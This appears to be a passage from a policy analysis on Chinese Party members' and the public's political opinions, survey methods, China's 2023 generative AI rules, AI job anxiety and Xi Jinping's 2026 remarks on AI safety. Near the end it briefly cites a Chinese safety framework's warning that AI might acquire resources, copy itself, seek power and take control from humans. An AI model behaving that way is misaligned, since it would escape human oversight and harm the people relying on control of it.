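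Party members are richer, more urban and better educated than the average person, so this pattern alone would suggest that they are more liberal. But they are also older. Truex (2025) reports in *What We Know About Public Opinion in China, and Why It Matters* that older people in Pan and Xu's data were less liberal about politics and less keen on markets, but also less nationalist. All these correlations were weaker than in democracies such as the United States, so knowing that someone is a rich graduate in Shanghai is a poor guide to their politics.

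The quiz also attracted people who enjoy political quizzes. A Chinese scholar who surveyed 1,750 urban adults found them much less liberal than the quiz takers. The South China Morning Post reported that he classed only 8 percent as leaning to the "right", which in China means wanting more individual freedom and a smaller government. Conservatives outnumbered them by about five to one. The public that researchers compare with Party members therefore looks quite different from one survey to the next.

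### Where members are less liberal

Not all researchers find that members are more liberal than the public. *A Spatial Valence Model of Political Participation in China* (Wu, 2018) uses a 2015 survey of 3,513 adults in 50 cities and combines their answers to twelve questions into two scales. One measures views on markets and state ownership, and the other measures how authoritarian or democratic a person's views are. Each scale has an average of zero and a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of one.

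The 409 Party members were almost exactly average in their views on markets. On the political scale they scored −0.205, more authoritarian than any of Wu's three groups of non-members: those who said they would never protest (−0.040), those who were unsure (0.094), and those who would consider protesting (0.288). Non-members as a whole averaged about 0.03, so the gap was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation.

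The gap is small, but chance would rarely produce one of that size with so many respondents. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a random member would be more authoritarian than a random non-member about 57 times in 100. After Wu controlled for age, education, sex and income, political views still helped, though less strongly, to predict whether someone belonged to the Party or would consider protesting, but views on markets no longer did.

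Wu probably disagrees with Ji and Jiang because they measured different things. The most heavily weighted statement on Wu's political scale was that Western multi-party systems do not suit China, and another was that copying Western freedom of speech would bring chaos. Members learn the Party's official position on both in their political classes, and Document No. 9 listed the underlying Western ideas among the false trends that officials must combat. By contrast, Party propaganda has promoted equality between men and women since Mao's time. A member can want courts that restrain corrupt officials, a fair chance for his daughter and more foreign science, and still think that competing parties would ruin the country.

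Wu's sample also came only from cities, where many non-members have degrees too. That probably removed much of members' educational advantage over the country as a whole, which makes the Party's influence easier to see. Suppose, in the invented example above, that Party classes made members at every level of education ten points less liberal about elections. The liberal share would then be 50 percent among members with degrees and 30 percent among those without, or 42 percent of all members, slightly below the public's 44. A survey would find almost no difference between members and the public, even though the classes had changed many members' views.

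Other research also distinguishes wanting better government from wanting rival parties. Truex describes a study by Jee and Zhang, who interviewed 62 people and ran an online survey with a technique that protects respondents. About 42 percent of the respondents opposed the current authoritarian system, but about half of these opponents also rejected multi-party democracy. These "non-democratic critics" tended to owe their status to the Party and the state, as many educated Party members do, and feared losing it in a democracy.

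Wenfang Tang, a political scientist who has surveyed China since the 1980s, reports in *Chinese Communist Party Members* (2012) that members were more likely than non-members to support the government and obey the state's orders. They also had more chances to take part in politics and felt more able to influence it. He describes them as resisting democracy outside the Party while promoting a kind of civil society inside it.

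Tang also found two camps among members. Orthodox members held on to the ideology and were more hostile to democracy. Pragmatic members, who were often younger and better educated, saw the Party as a way to get ahead and were less willing to give in to political pressure. His later chapter, *Same bed, different dreams* (2016), which draws on a random national sample of 3,989 people, again divides the Party into conservatives and pragmatists. An average for all members can hide this split. If recruitment brings in more pragmatists while promotion favours the orthodox, the Party as a whole could become more liberal while its upper ranks do not.

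### What members do for the Party

The Party can ask things of its members that it cannot ask of other people. *Who Wants to Be a Communist?* (Dickson 2013) used a survey of 3,874 adults in 50 cities, about 16 percent of whom were members. Student interviewers questioned them face to face in late 2010 and asked about membership only at the end, so that members would not feel they had to answer the earlier questions as members should.

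Members were about twice as likely as others to have voted in elections for local people's congresses, the lowest level of China's legislature (58 percent against 28). More of them had given money or goods to good causes (84 percent against 70) and donated blood (19 percent against 13). These differences remained after Dickson controlled for age, education, sex and income. He calls this behaviour "mobilised loyalty", because the Party organises its members to vote and donate as an example to others. After the Sichuan earthquake of 2008, for instance, it mobilised them to give almost 10 billion yuan. However, membership made no clear difference to volunteering once Dickson controlled for education.

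Party members differed from other people much less in their opinions than in their behaviour. Dickson combined ten questions about support for and trust in the Party, the government, the courts and other institutions into an index from 0 to 100. With other factors held constant, membership added about three points to support for the central institutions and less than one point for the local ones, too little to distinguish from chance. Satisfaction with how China practises democracy mattered far more. Each step up a four-point scale went with 8.5 more points of support for the central institutions, but members were only slightly more satisfied than everyone else.

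People's reasons for joining the Party differed by generation. Older members more often said they joined to serve the people, to work for communism or because they had faith in the Party. Those who grew up after Mao's death more often mentioned their careers, political advancement or social status, though most of them also said they wanted to serve the people. Dickson found that membership was the most important qualification for top government jobs, ahead of a degree, and that it also helped in state-owned companies. In 2011 the Party accepted only about one in seven of its 21.6 million applicants.

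Careerists are unlikely to defend a failing policy out of faith in Marx, but they might defend it out of fear for their jobs, which has the same effect on the policy. Dickson collected his data in 2010, two years before Xi came to power. Xi has since intensified political education and discipline, so members today may be more careful about what they say, or more convinced, than they were then.

### Fear and the honesty of answers

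People who live under an authoritarian government may give a safe answer to a survey instead of a true one. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification and used it to explain why communist governments that had seemed popular, or at least secure, fell so suddenly. It could distort a comparison of Party members with the public, because the two groups may not be equally afraid to answer truthfully.

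A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without revealing what any one of them thinks. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. The control group sees several harmless statements, and the treatment group sees the same ones plus a sensitive statement, such as "I support Comrade Xi Jinping's leadership". Respondents say only how many of the statements they agree with, not which ones. Because the groups are random, the difference between their averages estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement. For example, if the control group agrees with 1.6 statements on average and the treatment group with 2.3, about 70 percent support Xi.

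Several teams have run list experiments in China. The table gives the percentage of people who agreed when asked directly and the percentage estimated from the list.

| Survey | Statement | Asked directly | List estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wenfang Tang, 2012–13, face to face | Trusts the central government | 92 | 88 |
| Nicholson and Huang (2022), in *Making the List*; survey of 2018, online | Trusts the central government | 90 | 77 |
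| The same survey | Trusts the local government | 72 | 67 |
| The same survey | Supports ending the presidential term limit | 60 | 37 |
| Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*; two surveys of 2020, online | Supports Xi's leadership | about 95 | 65–70 |
| The same surveys | Thinks China's system of government is the best | 85–89 | just over 50 |

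The size of the exaggeration varies widely. Tang's experiment used the World Values Survey's nationally representative sample, but Carter and colleagues point out that the answers were less anonymous because some of the harmless statements, such as attending a sports match every week, were easy to check. Their own experiments covered about 2,000 people in June 2020 and another 2,000 in November. They suspect that even their lower figures are too high, because people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. Nicholson and Huang surveyed 1,602 people, who were younger and better educated than the country as a whole, and weighted the answers to match Chinese internet users. Their estimate for the term limit leaves out people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question, and it is too imprecise to prove that most people opposed Xi's change to the constitution. But respondents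 exaggerated their support for that change more than their trust in either level of government. On most of the questions in the table, a majority still supported the authorities after the correction.

When Carter and colleagues asked directly, Party members and non-members reported equal support for the regime. In the list experiments, members were about ten points more supportive. Non-members had therefore hidden more of their opposition when asked directly.

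This difference calls for some caution because the estimate for members may be imprecise. If one of the surveys included 300 members, about 150 of them would have seen each list. With a typical standard deviation of 0.8 statements, the estimate for members alone would have a standard error of about nine percentage points, nearly as large as the difference. The difference is more credible because it appeared consistently across the questions and in both surveys.

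People can also hide their views by not answering. *In Search of Self-Censorship*, by Xiaoxiao Shen and Rory Truex, found that refusing to answer sensitive questions was more common among non-members, women, older people and the lower and middle classes. Robinson and Tannenberg's list experiments showed a partly different pattern. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States*, an early version of their study, put the exaggeration at 16 to 22 points and found the most among wealthy, urban, female and younger people. The two results are compatible if people with less status tend to avoid a dangerous question while people with more to lose give the approved answer.

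The effect of falsification on comparisons between members and the public depends on the question. If non-members are more afraid to criticise the political system, direct surveys make them look more loyal and conservative than they are. Members would then seem relatively liberal about politics even if they were not, and Wu's finding that members are more authoritarian may understate the true difference. Ji and Jiang tested for falsification and report that their result holds. Their finding on gender is in any case more reliable than their finding on political institutions, because hardly anyone in China fears punishment for an opinion about housework or daughters.

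### Officials

Officials have power over policy that ordinary members lack, and they get far more political training. The Government of Canada's *Changing ideological influence in China* compiles surveys by Chinese researchers from the mid-2010s. Its largest sample of officials was 1,300 people from Anhui province, of whom 1,067 were Party members and most held middle or senior posts. Almost 80 percent chose Marxism as their belief system. Ninety percent supported the ideas and policies the Party had put forward since Xi took over, and 60 percent attributed foreign criticism of China to Western jealousy of its rise.

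Surveys of other groups in the same collection found much less enthusiasm. Among 200 students in Hefei, Anhui, 38 percent thought China could try a Western multi-party system. In six villages in the Yanglin area, nearly two-thirds of respondents had never heard of the local study sessions on Marxism, and more than half said the theory was too distant from their lives. Even villagers who belonged to the Party were not interested. Among student Party members, 78 percent at one college said they believed in Marxism, while at private universities in Liaoning province 60 percent strongly believed in communism and 15 percent did not believe in it at all. The samples were small and the questions differed from place to place, so these figures allow only a rough ranking, with officials the most orthodox, then student members, then everyone else.

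The officials' other answers make them look less dogmatic. Sixty percent agreed at least to some extent that corruption and problems such as housing, health care and jobs were a greater threat than ideological challenges, while 25 percent disagreed. Asked what most damaged people's acceptance of the core socialist values, the largest group (31 percent) named corruption and abuse of power, and 16 percent blamed ineffective teaching of the values. Between a fifth and a quarter used foreign media. Officials can evidently call themselves Marxists and still think that good public services help the Party more than ideological teaching does.

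It is also unclear how many of the 80 percent meant it, since choosing another belief system could end a career. Zang, Xiong and Zhang (2023), in *The Factors that Shape Chinese Officials' Political Attitudes*, tested the effect of such pressure with a survey experiment in provincial Party schools, where officials train for promotion. Officials' answers to sensitive questions moved closer to the Party's values under political pressure. Officials whose parents belonged to the Party had less favourable attitudes towards it than other officials, but pressure narrowed the gap. So an ordinary questionnaire, filled in at work, probably makes officials look more alike and more orthodox than they are.

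Neither these surveys nor those of ordinary members measure dogmatism directly. They don't show whether conservatives would change their minds if a conservative policy failed, or whether liberals are dogmatic about markets. Researchers could test this better by asking officials about a policy such as support for state-owned chip makers, and telling a random half of them that it had wasted a lot of money. If the officials who heard about the waste supported the policy as strongly as the others, and gave doctrine as their reason, they would be dogmatic in the sense that matters for AI. Researchers could also vary whether they say Xi endorsed the policy, to help separate belief in doctrine from loyalty to him.

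Greg Distelhorst surveyed serving officials in several regions in 2015 and 2016. According to the Center for the Study of Contemporary China's *The Political Beliefs of Chinese Officials*, he asked for their views on specific matters such as minimum wages, monopolies and protection from foreign competition, instead of asking which political label they preferred. He described his respondents as "high enough in rank to matter, but low enough in rank to be surveyed".

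### From members to the leadership

Politburo members do not take part in political scientists' surveys, so using surveys as evidence about the leadership means assuming that the Politburo's 22 members resemble the Party's 101 million members, or at least the officials just below them. But Politburo members have spent thirty or forty years competing for promotion, and that competition affects what kind of person reaches the top.

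A small bias in promotions can have a large effect over a career. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that 52 percent of members hold liberal views, and that at each promotion a liberal is two-thirds as likely to succeed as other members. After five promotions, only about 12 percent of those remaining would be liberal. This could happen without anyone changing their views or any single promotion looking like a purge of liberals. The share would fall further if the Party also removed people later for disloyalty, as Xi has done on a large scale.

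The bias could also work in the other direction. If the Party promoted the most capable people, and those people were also the best educated, its leaders might be more liberal on some matters than its members. In *Reassessing the Quality of Government in China*, more than 2,500 municipal officials reported more promotion on merit than American federal employees did in almost every agency. Some may have flattered their employer, but the difference remained after the researchers excluded the officials most likely to do so. Skill may therefore count for a good deal in city government. Higher up, Shih and his co-authors found that education and ties to top leaders both helped officials rise. Well-educated officials with powerful patrons can easily hold orthodox views.

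Where outsiders can check, the leadership's behaviour does not match the average member's views. Ji and Jiang found that members support equality between men and women more than the public does, but there has not been a woman on the Politburo since 2022. They also found that members give more support to checks and balances, but the leadership had the presidential term limit abolished and condemned the separation of powers in Document No. 9. This does not prove what any leader privately thinks about women or courts, since there have been few women in senior posts for decades and Xi had his own reasons for staying in office. Still, predictions of the leadership's choices based on Ji and Jiang's results would have been wrong in both cases.

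Age is another reason for caution. Xi turned 16 in 1969, during the Cultural Revolution, and in Dickson's survey members of that generation gave ideological reasons for joining more often than younger members did. Dickson reports that college students made up about 40 percent of new members in 2010, more than any other group. Even if these younger members are as pragmatic as Dickson and Tang found, none of them will reach the Politburo for decades, and many will have left or fallen from favour by then. The most recent of these surveys to separate members from non-members dates from November 2020, before ChatGPT and the large purges of Xi's third term.

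The closest thing to a candid interview with a top leader is the memoir of Zhao Ziyang, the Party's general secretary until 1989. Zhao lost his post after opposing the use of the army against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and he spent the rest of his life under house arrest. He recorded the memoir in secret, and it appeared in 2009, four years after his death. In it he concluded that Western parliamentary democracy was the best system available and that China should move towards it. He reached that view mostly after he lost power, and nothing he had said in office suggested it.

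## Whether public opinion reaches the leadership

China's leaders do not compete with rival parties in elections, so they can stay in office while holding views very different from the public's. Public opinion can affect their decisions only if they have another reason to care about it, such as fear of unrest or a wish for support in a crisis.

Some analysts believe that popular nationalism pushes the leaders into a tougher foreign policy than they would choose themselves. Others believe that the leaders shape public opinion through schools, the media and censorship, and then cite it when that helps them. Sceptics think the leaders mostly ignore the public, except on small matters that local officials can settle. Most of the research concerns territorial disputes and local welfare, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork.

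### How nationalist the public is

Chinese diplomats often say that the Chinese people would not accept a compromise. In *How Hawkish Is the Chinese Public?* (2019), the political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss drew on five surveys of citizens, internet users and elites. Most earlier surveys had measured national pride, but Weiss looked at opinions on foreign policy, since someone can be very proud of China and still not want it to fight.

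She found more hawks than doves. Younger people were more hawkish than older ones, although they may not have been more nationalist. Internet users and elites were even more likely to want China to invest in military strength and rely on it. A leader who judges public opinion from social media will therefore overestimate how hawkish the public is.

Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard pointed out that most writers who claimed Chinese nationalism was rising had no baseline. He took his from the Beijing Area Survey, which he and researchers at Peking University had run since 1998. They repeatedly asked Beijing residents whether they would rather be citizens of China than of any other country, whether China was better than most countries, and whether people should support their government even when it was wrong. The answers up to 2015 showed no steady rise in nationalism. ChinaFile's *Surprise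 Findings* reports that young people were also less nationalistic than their elders.

Johnston and Weiss can both be right, because a public can be hawkish for decades without becoming more so. But if nationalism did not rise while China's behaviour in the East and South China Seas grew tougher, rising nationalism can't have caused the change. In a review of the literature, Duan also doubts the connection, because most questions about how popular nationalism would produce an assertive policy remain unanswered. Johnston's data, though, come from one privileged city and end before the trade war, the pandemic and the American restrictions on chips.

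Later surveys elsewhere also found plenty of national pride. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, 69 percent of Chinese respondents said their country's unique character made it the greatest in the world, and 30 percent said it was no greater than others. The Chicago Council's *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* reports that 48 percent of respondents preferred a shared leadership role for China in the world and 41 percent a dominant one. Pan and Xu, whose online quiz supplied much of the evidence on Chinese ideology, concluded that many Chinese are very patriotic but very few would support a war for patriotic goals. CSIS's *Public Opinion in China* adds that this is especially true of richer and better educated people. These surveys asked different questions from Johnston's, so they don't show whether his trend continued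 after 2015.

### Whether leaders can back down

Even a hawkish public would not constrain China's leaders if they could persuade it to accept backing down. In *Can China Back Down?*, Quek and Johnston (2017) tested this possibility with a survey experiment in China in 2015. They described a hypothetical conflict with Japan and varied the Chinese government's response to see which approaches made a peaceful resolution more acceptable to respondents.

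The government could make the public more willing to accept a retreat by threatening Japan with economic sanctions instead of force, appealing to China's identity as a peaceful nation, accepting mediation by the United Nations, or stressing the damage a war would do to China's economy. Military threats from the United States had the opposite effect and could make people more hostile, leaving Chinese leaders less room to back down.

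The experiment supports the view that leaders steer the public, at least when they want to calm it. It is weaker evidence about a real crisis, when people would also see angry videos and hear from retired generals, and the government's reassurances would compete with months of its own propaganda. Censors could remove some of this material.

Experiments since then have found similar reactions to threats. Quek and others ran parallel experiments in China and the United States, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members*. The public in both countries behaved in line with the "security dilemma", in which each side's efforts to protect itself look threatening to the other. Asking people to see the dispute from the other side's perspective could backfire when they felt that their identity or goals were under threat. *Harnessing the Masses* (Yue, 2021), a dissertation on Chinese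 public opinion and foreign policy, found that the state could mobilise nationalism behind hawkish policies when circumstances favoured it, as in a territorial dispute. But blind patriotism and passive loyalty did not fully explain people's views.

Leaders may also find an angry public useful. Green-Riley (2024) summarises earlier work in which Weiss argued that the government can suppress nationalist protests or allow them, and that allowing them strengthens its position in negotiations. Many foreign embassies follow discussions on the social network Weibo, according to Asia Society's *Future Crises in the Indo-Pacific*. The government's claim that its people would never accept a concession is more convincing when foreign diplomats can read the people's posts.

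Popular nationalism would matter most to AI decisions if China and the United States negotiated limits on the technology. Quek and Johnston's results suggest that Xi could win public support for such limits by stressing peace, the economy or the United Nations, but that this would be harder if Washington had just threatened him. Their experiment was about warships, so applying it to AI is an extrapolation. Most people have no fixed opinion on AI, so the leaders would probably have even more freedom than they have over disputed islands. There is no good evidence that nationalist feeling forced any of the AI decisions so far. The leadership had its own reasons to want Chinese chips and would have wanted them without public pressure.

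### How officials respond to complaints

Researchers have learned most about the public's influence by writing to local governments. For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posed as residents and posted requests on the official web forums of 2,103 counties, about 73 percent of the total. They asked for help obtaining *dibao*, a cash benefit for people whose income falls below a local minimum. Each county was randomly assigned one of four versions of the message. One contained only the request. The others each added a hint of collective action, a threat to complain to higher levels of government, or a claim to be a loyal, long-standing Party member. The researchers checked for replies after 10 and 20 working days.

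About a third of the counties answered the plain request. Either threat raised the response rate by 8 to 10 percentage points. Party membership made no clear difference, although the experiment could have missed a small benefit. If the four groups were equal in size, at about 526 counties each, the standard error of a difference between two groups would be about three percentage points. The hint of collective action also made counties more likely to reply publicly, perhaps because officials wanted to calm other readers too.

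These officials were answering to their superiors as well as to residents. The county office that handles such messages sends regular summaries to the county's leaders, and its superiors judge it on how quickly and fully it deals with complaints. A resident who threatens to appeal to higher authorities is therefore helping the central government supervise local officials it can't easily watch. Beijing has good reason to encourage this kind of participation, whatever it thinks of public opinion in general.

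In *Constituency Service under Nondemocratic Rule*, Distelhorst and Hou sent more than 1,200 realistic appeals to Chinese mayors and found the service comparable to that of similar institutions in democracies. Service was better in places with more modern economies and more intense social conflict. In the national experiment behind *Citizen Participation and Government Accountability*, researchers appealed to regulators about firms that were breaking pollution limits. Appeals made publicly on social media reduced the firms' later violations by 60 percent.

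But officials can reply to one person without changing policy. In *Conditional Receptivity to Citizen Participation*, Meng, Pan and Yang (2017) looked more directly at policymaking by surveying 1,377 provincial and city officials. They asked whether the officials would consider citizens' suggestions when making policy, and randomly varied whether the suggestions came through formal institutions or the internet. Officials were about equally willing in both cases, except that those who saw relations between the state and citizens as antagonistic were less open to suggestions from the internet. So officials may stop listening when people are angriest. The survey also measured only what officials said, and they could easily say they welcomed advice without acting on it.

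Evidence of what governments did is more persuasive. In *From Internet to Social Safety Net* (2019), Jiang, Meng and Zhang analysed more than 900,000 petitions on a large online platform, many of them about the problems of poorer people in rural and suburban areas. Local governments that received more petitions put more emphasis on social welfare and extended a key programme for people on low incomes.

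These studies show that officials sometimes respond to the public, contrary to the sceptics' claim that they always ignore it. But people asked for things that national policy already promised, such as a benefit or the enforcement of pollution limits, and the officials who responded ranked far below the Politburo. An office worker whose employer broke the law by replacing her with software might get a similar response. None of the experiments tested whether the public can change the leadership's mind, for example by objecting that China is developing AI too fast.

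### The 2023 rules for generative AI

The central government formally asked for the public's views on AI in April 2023. The internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI and accepted comments until 10 May. The final version appeared in July and took effect on 15 August. Besides softening the demand for accurate training data, the government made these changes:

| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final rules, July 2023 |
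|---|---|---|
| Research | Developers covered as well as providers | Exempt if the service isn't open to the public in mainland China |
| Security assessment | Before any service opens to the public | Only for services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people |
| Banned output | Provider must retrain the model within three months to stop a recurrence | Provider must act promptly and correct the model, with no fixed deadline |
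| Users' identity | Provider must check real names | No such duty in these rules |
| Profiling | No profiling of users from what they type | Ban removed; provider may not collect unnecessary personal data |
| Excessive use | Provider must prevent over-reliance by all users | Duty covers minors only |
| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where no other law sets a penalty | No separate fines; penalties come from existing laws |

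Companies gained from almost every change. Users lost the ban on profiling, and adults also lost the protection against excessive use. Users gained some privacy when the duty to check real names disappeared, although other Chinese laws still require identity checks for many online services. They also got chatbots sooner, since Baidu and other companies opened theirs to the public within weeks of the rules taking effect. The final rules kept the duty to uphold the core socialist values, and nobody could safely have campaigned to remove it.

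The regulator did not publish the comments it received, so outsiders can't tell how many came from companies, scholars or ordinary users. But the changes suit companies and the ministries that promote industry, and the final text includes new passages supporting chips, computing power and innovation. That fits Singer and Sheehan's account, in which the leaders, shocked by ChatGPT, eased control so that Chinese companies could catch up.

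In *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*, Sheehan adds that the leaders put the National Development and Reform Commission in charge of coordinating AI policy, probably in the second half of 2023. If that date is right, the new role came too late to explain the softer text, although the commission helped to issue it. Firms and scholars supplied reasons and wording for a change the leadership already wanted, and the public consultation probably mattered little.

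### Optimism and fear

In most international polls, the Chinese are among the strongest supporters of AI. Qian, in *China's AI optimism isn't what it seems*, cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, in which more than 85 percent of Chinese respondents saw AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 percent of Americans. In a 2025 study by the University of Queensland and KPMG, 73 percent of the Chinese were willing to trust what AI systems produce and share information with them at work (52 percent of Americans), and 88 percent used AI intentionally (48 percent of Americans).

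Polls on jobs seem to contradict one another. The South China Morning Post's *Less than 10% of Chinese public worried about AI destroying jobs* (2026) reports a University College London survey in which fewer than 10 percent of Chinese respondents worried that AI would reduce job openings. The Star's *Sink or swim* (2026) reports that 85.5 percent of about 11,800 working professionals surveyed in 2025 by the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business in Beijing said AI might put them out of work within three years. The results may differ because professionals are more exposed to chatbots than builders or cooks, and because it is easier to agree that something might happen than to name it as a worry. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* describes a Tencent survey of more than 3,000 internet users in which nearly 80 percent feared that AI would devalue their skills. Younger respondents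 were more anxious about work.

One person can hold both views. Qian argues that the mass layoffs of the late 1990s, when more than 24 million state-sector workers lost their jobs, taught many Chinese families that the only permissible response to disruption is to adapt. People afraid of being left behind learn to use AI and then appear in polls as enthusiastic users. Respondents may also overstate their optimism for fear of giving a wrong answer, although praising AI carries much less political weight than praising Xi.

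The polls' questions differ too much to show whether fear of job loss has grown. Sheehan's evidence of a rise comes from policy insiders. In early 2024 he asked about a dozen influential Chinese experts on AI policy to rank seven risks over the coming decade, and they put jobs sixth. When he repeated the survey in early 2026, jobs came second, almost level with misinformation. He calls these surveys "very unscientific", and they measure the views of people who advise the government rather than the public's.

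State media try to manage how the public feels about AI. In September 2026 Xinhua's *Why do Chinese take a more optimistic view of AI?* publicised a survey in which 69 percent of Chinese people thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, and suggested that practical benefits and stronger legal safeguards might explain this. Sheehan quotes a Science and Technology Daily headline that called for both AI and technological anxiety to be "controllable". The newspaper wanted companies to stop exaggerating what AI could do, and online platforms to stop telling people that they would fall behind without it.

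### From a taxi company's letter to the State Council

A local dispute appears to have made officials worry about jobs more than any poll has. In June 2024 a taxi company in Wuhan published a letter complaining that technology companies were "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. Most of it was about ride-hailing apps, but people online seized on the part about robotaxis, which Baidu was introducing in the city. Two weeks later one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt, and the argument became one of the most discussed topics on Chinese social media.

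Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that the outcry had changed how officials thought about AI and jobs. One of his contacts also described a kind of strike in which drivers hailed robotaxis and cancelled at the last minute until the system stopped working. Semafor's *‘FOBO’ is driving China's AI anxiety* reports the strike as fact, but Sheehan searched for a record of it and found none. If it happened, it would help explain why a brief online quarrel had so much influence, because the Party fears organised action far more than complaints. Local officials showed the same sensitivity in the county experiment.

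Workers have few other ways to organise. China's official trade unions have roughly 300 million members, but they are part of the Party apparatus and can't lead strikes. When workers in Shenzhen tried to unionise independently in 2018, some went to jail. Going to court has worked better, at least when the authorities want to publicise a case. ChinaTalk describes a Beijing arbitration ruling from December 2025 and a Hangzhou court ruling from April 2026 that both rejected the argument that an employer may dismiss someone simply because AI can do the job more cheaply. State media once compared opponents of self-driving cars to the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines, but as complaints continued, they began to treat fear of automation as a legitimate problem for the government to solve.

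On 23 October 2026 the State Council's General Office published guidelines on AI and employment with 18 measures. They tell local governments to be careful about the scope and pace of AI in industries that employ many people. Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem* calls this the first time a body of this rank has so clearly asked for slower adoption. The guidelines also ask officials to assess how certain AI projects will affect jobs. According to Rai (2026), in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?*, companies that introduce AI on a large scale should set up an "unemployment buffer period", with early notice to workers and help finding new work. But Infobae's *China pide cautela al sustituir trabajadores por IA* (2026) points out that the guidelines contain no general obligations or deadlines for firms.

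Public opinion probably contributed to this, but it wasn't the only influence. Youth unemployment was already above 15 percent, and The Straits Times' *Xi's AI ambitions collide with China's fragile employment market* cites a count by Freedom House, an American monitoring group, showing wage protests at their highest level since at least 2023. The economic figures alone would have given leaders reason to act, even if nobody had complained about robotaxis. Evidence that public opinion influenced the Politburo itself is thin. Sheehan heard that He Lifeng, a vice premier and Politburo member, had become worried about AI and jobs and commissioned a study, but he warns that this is a rumour.

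So far the public has won some delay, some legal protection and a promise of retraining. But Baidu's robotaxis have spread from Wuhan to at least 22 cities, and the State Council still wants AI throughout the economy. Some Chinese scholars have proposed a robot tax to pay for better social insurance, but the leadership has not adopted it. Xi's published warnings against "welfarism" also make it dangerous for an official to suggest large cash payments to displaced workers.

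## What the leaders believe about advanced AI

How capable the leadership wants Chinese AI to become depends more on what the leaders think the technology is than on public complaints. Complaints have influenced how fast Chinese employers are allowed to replace workders with AI, but nobody has shown that they influence how capable the leadership wants the technology to be. The leaders may expect AGI and want China to reach it early. They may fear that people could lose control of very capable systems. Or they may regard AI as an industrial technology like electricity, which needs safety rules but does not call for special alarm. One person can hold more than one of these beliefs, and the leaders may not all agree.

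Nearly all the evidence concerns Xi, since other Politburo members seldom say anything about AI in public that he has not already said. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came close to doing so at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, when he warned that reckless competition between countries over AI could become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He also said that a driver needs working brakes before he can press the accelerator with confidence. Three months later Xi called the risks of AI "unprecedented".

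### The Shanghai speech

On 17 July 2026 Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, attending in person for the first time. Outsiders knew his main earlier statements on AI only from edited summaries of Politburo sessions, but this time the government released a complete text, Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026).

Most of the speech is about development. Xi credited American scientists with founding the field at Dartmouth in 1956 and placed AI in the same line as the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He praised smart devices and factories, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence. On this evidence alone, he sees AI as the latest in a series of industrial technologies.

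Xi Jinping also asked, "How to get along with thinking machines?", a question that did not arise with earlier machines such as the steam engine. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of specialists, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin connects the question to a vision the leadership has developed over a decade, in which people work alongside machine intelligence but keep it firmly under control. Xi also called AI a "trusted tool for humanity". He wants machines that think but remain tools, and he did not explain how that would work.

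Xi made safety the second of his four main points. He asked all countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. This distinction became prominent with a 2025 government framework on AI safety, according to *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* (Sheehan, 2026). Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as flaws in a model or poor training data. Secondary risks arise when people use or misuse it, and the framework includes "catastrophic risks" among the results. Arcesati thinks Xi's phrase hints that he may be worried about safety flaws in the design of models. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group found safety's position in the speech more significant, because Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end or mention it briefly among other topics.

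Xi has demanded that AI remain "always under human control". As far as Sheehan can tell, the wording first appeared in 2021, in ethical norms by a committee of academics that advises the science ministry, and Xi adopted it in 2023 in his Global AI Governance Initiative. The related word "controllable" has changed its meaning. In the 2010s officials mostly used it for the state's control over the technology, and they began to write explicitly about humanity losing control only in the early 2020s.

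Xi's strongest language came at the end. He quoted an old saying, "A man of wisdom adapts to changes; a man of knowledge acts by circumstances", and called on governments to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In a more literal translation given by Sheehan, the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve these measures. Xi's link between safety work and the pace of AI is hard to explain if he thinks of AI only as better factory equipment.

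Sheehan suspects the saying was a signal that China may change its approach, including its support for open models, if the technology changes. He admits he may be reading too much into it. Xi appears to have used the same saying in a 2013 speech to the Boao Forum about economic reform, so it may just be one of his favourite quotations.

Specialists disagree about what Xi meant by "loss of control" (失控). Arcesati thinks he most likely meant AI systems going astray, and notes that this was Xi's first known use of the term for AI. Sheehan is more cautious because Chinese officials have also used the term for accidents in factories that AI helps to run. The most alarming official meaning appears in the first version of the safety framework, published in September 2024, which warned that AI might one day acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans.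 Officials trying to interpret Xi's remark could easily find that passage, whether or not he had it in mind.

Arcesati still sees no clear sign that the leaders worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue its developers' intended goals. Lu attributes the leaders' new tone to China's progress. When Chinese models lagged, she writes, decision-makers treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought it enough to regulate applications. As the models approached the frontier, the leaders had more reason to show that they shared foreign concerns. Her explanation resembles Singer and Sheehan's account, in which the leadership tightens control when it feels confident. It also implies that the leaders would lose interest in safety if Chinese models fell further behind. By November 2026, some analysts expected the models to do so. Xi raised human control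 with Donald Trump again that month, but a single meeting is weak evidence that the leaders' interest will last.

Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, focused more on regulators. She expected them to demand more testing before companies release models and to set stricter rules on what may be released, without giving up open models. Her forecast has held up fairly well. In October the Commerce Ministry published draft export controls, citing human control of AI as one reason, and in December DeepSeek adopted a formal procedure for deciding which models to open. Neither step shows what Xi believes, because officials would have acted on his words whatever he meant by them.

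### The speeches of January and early July

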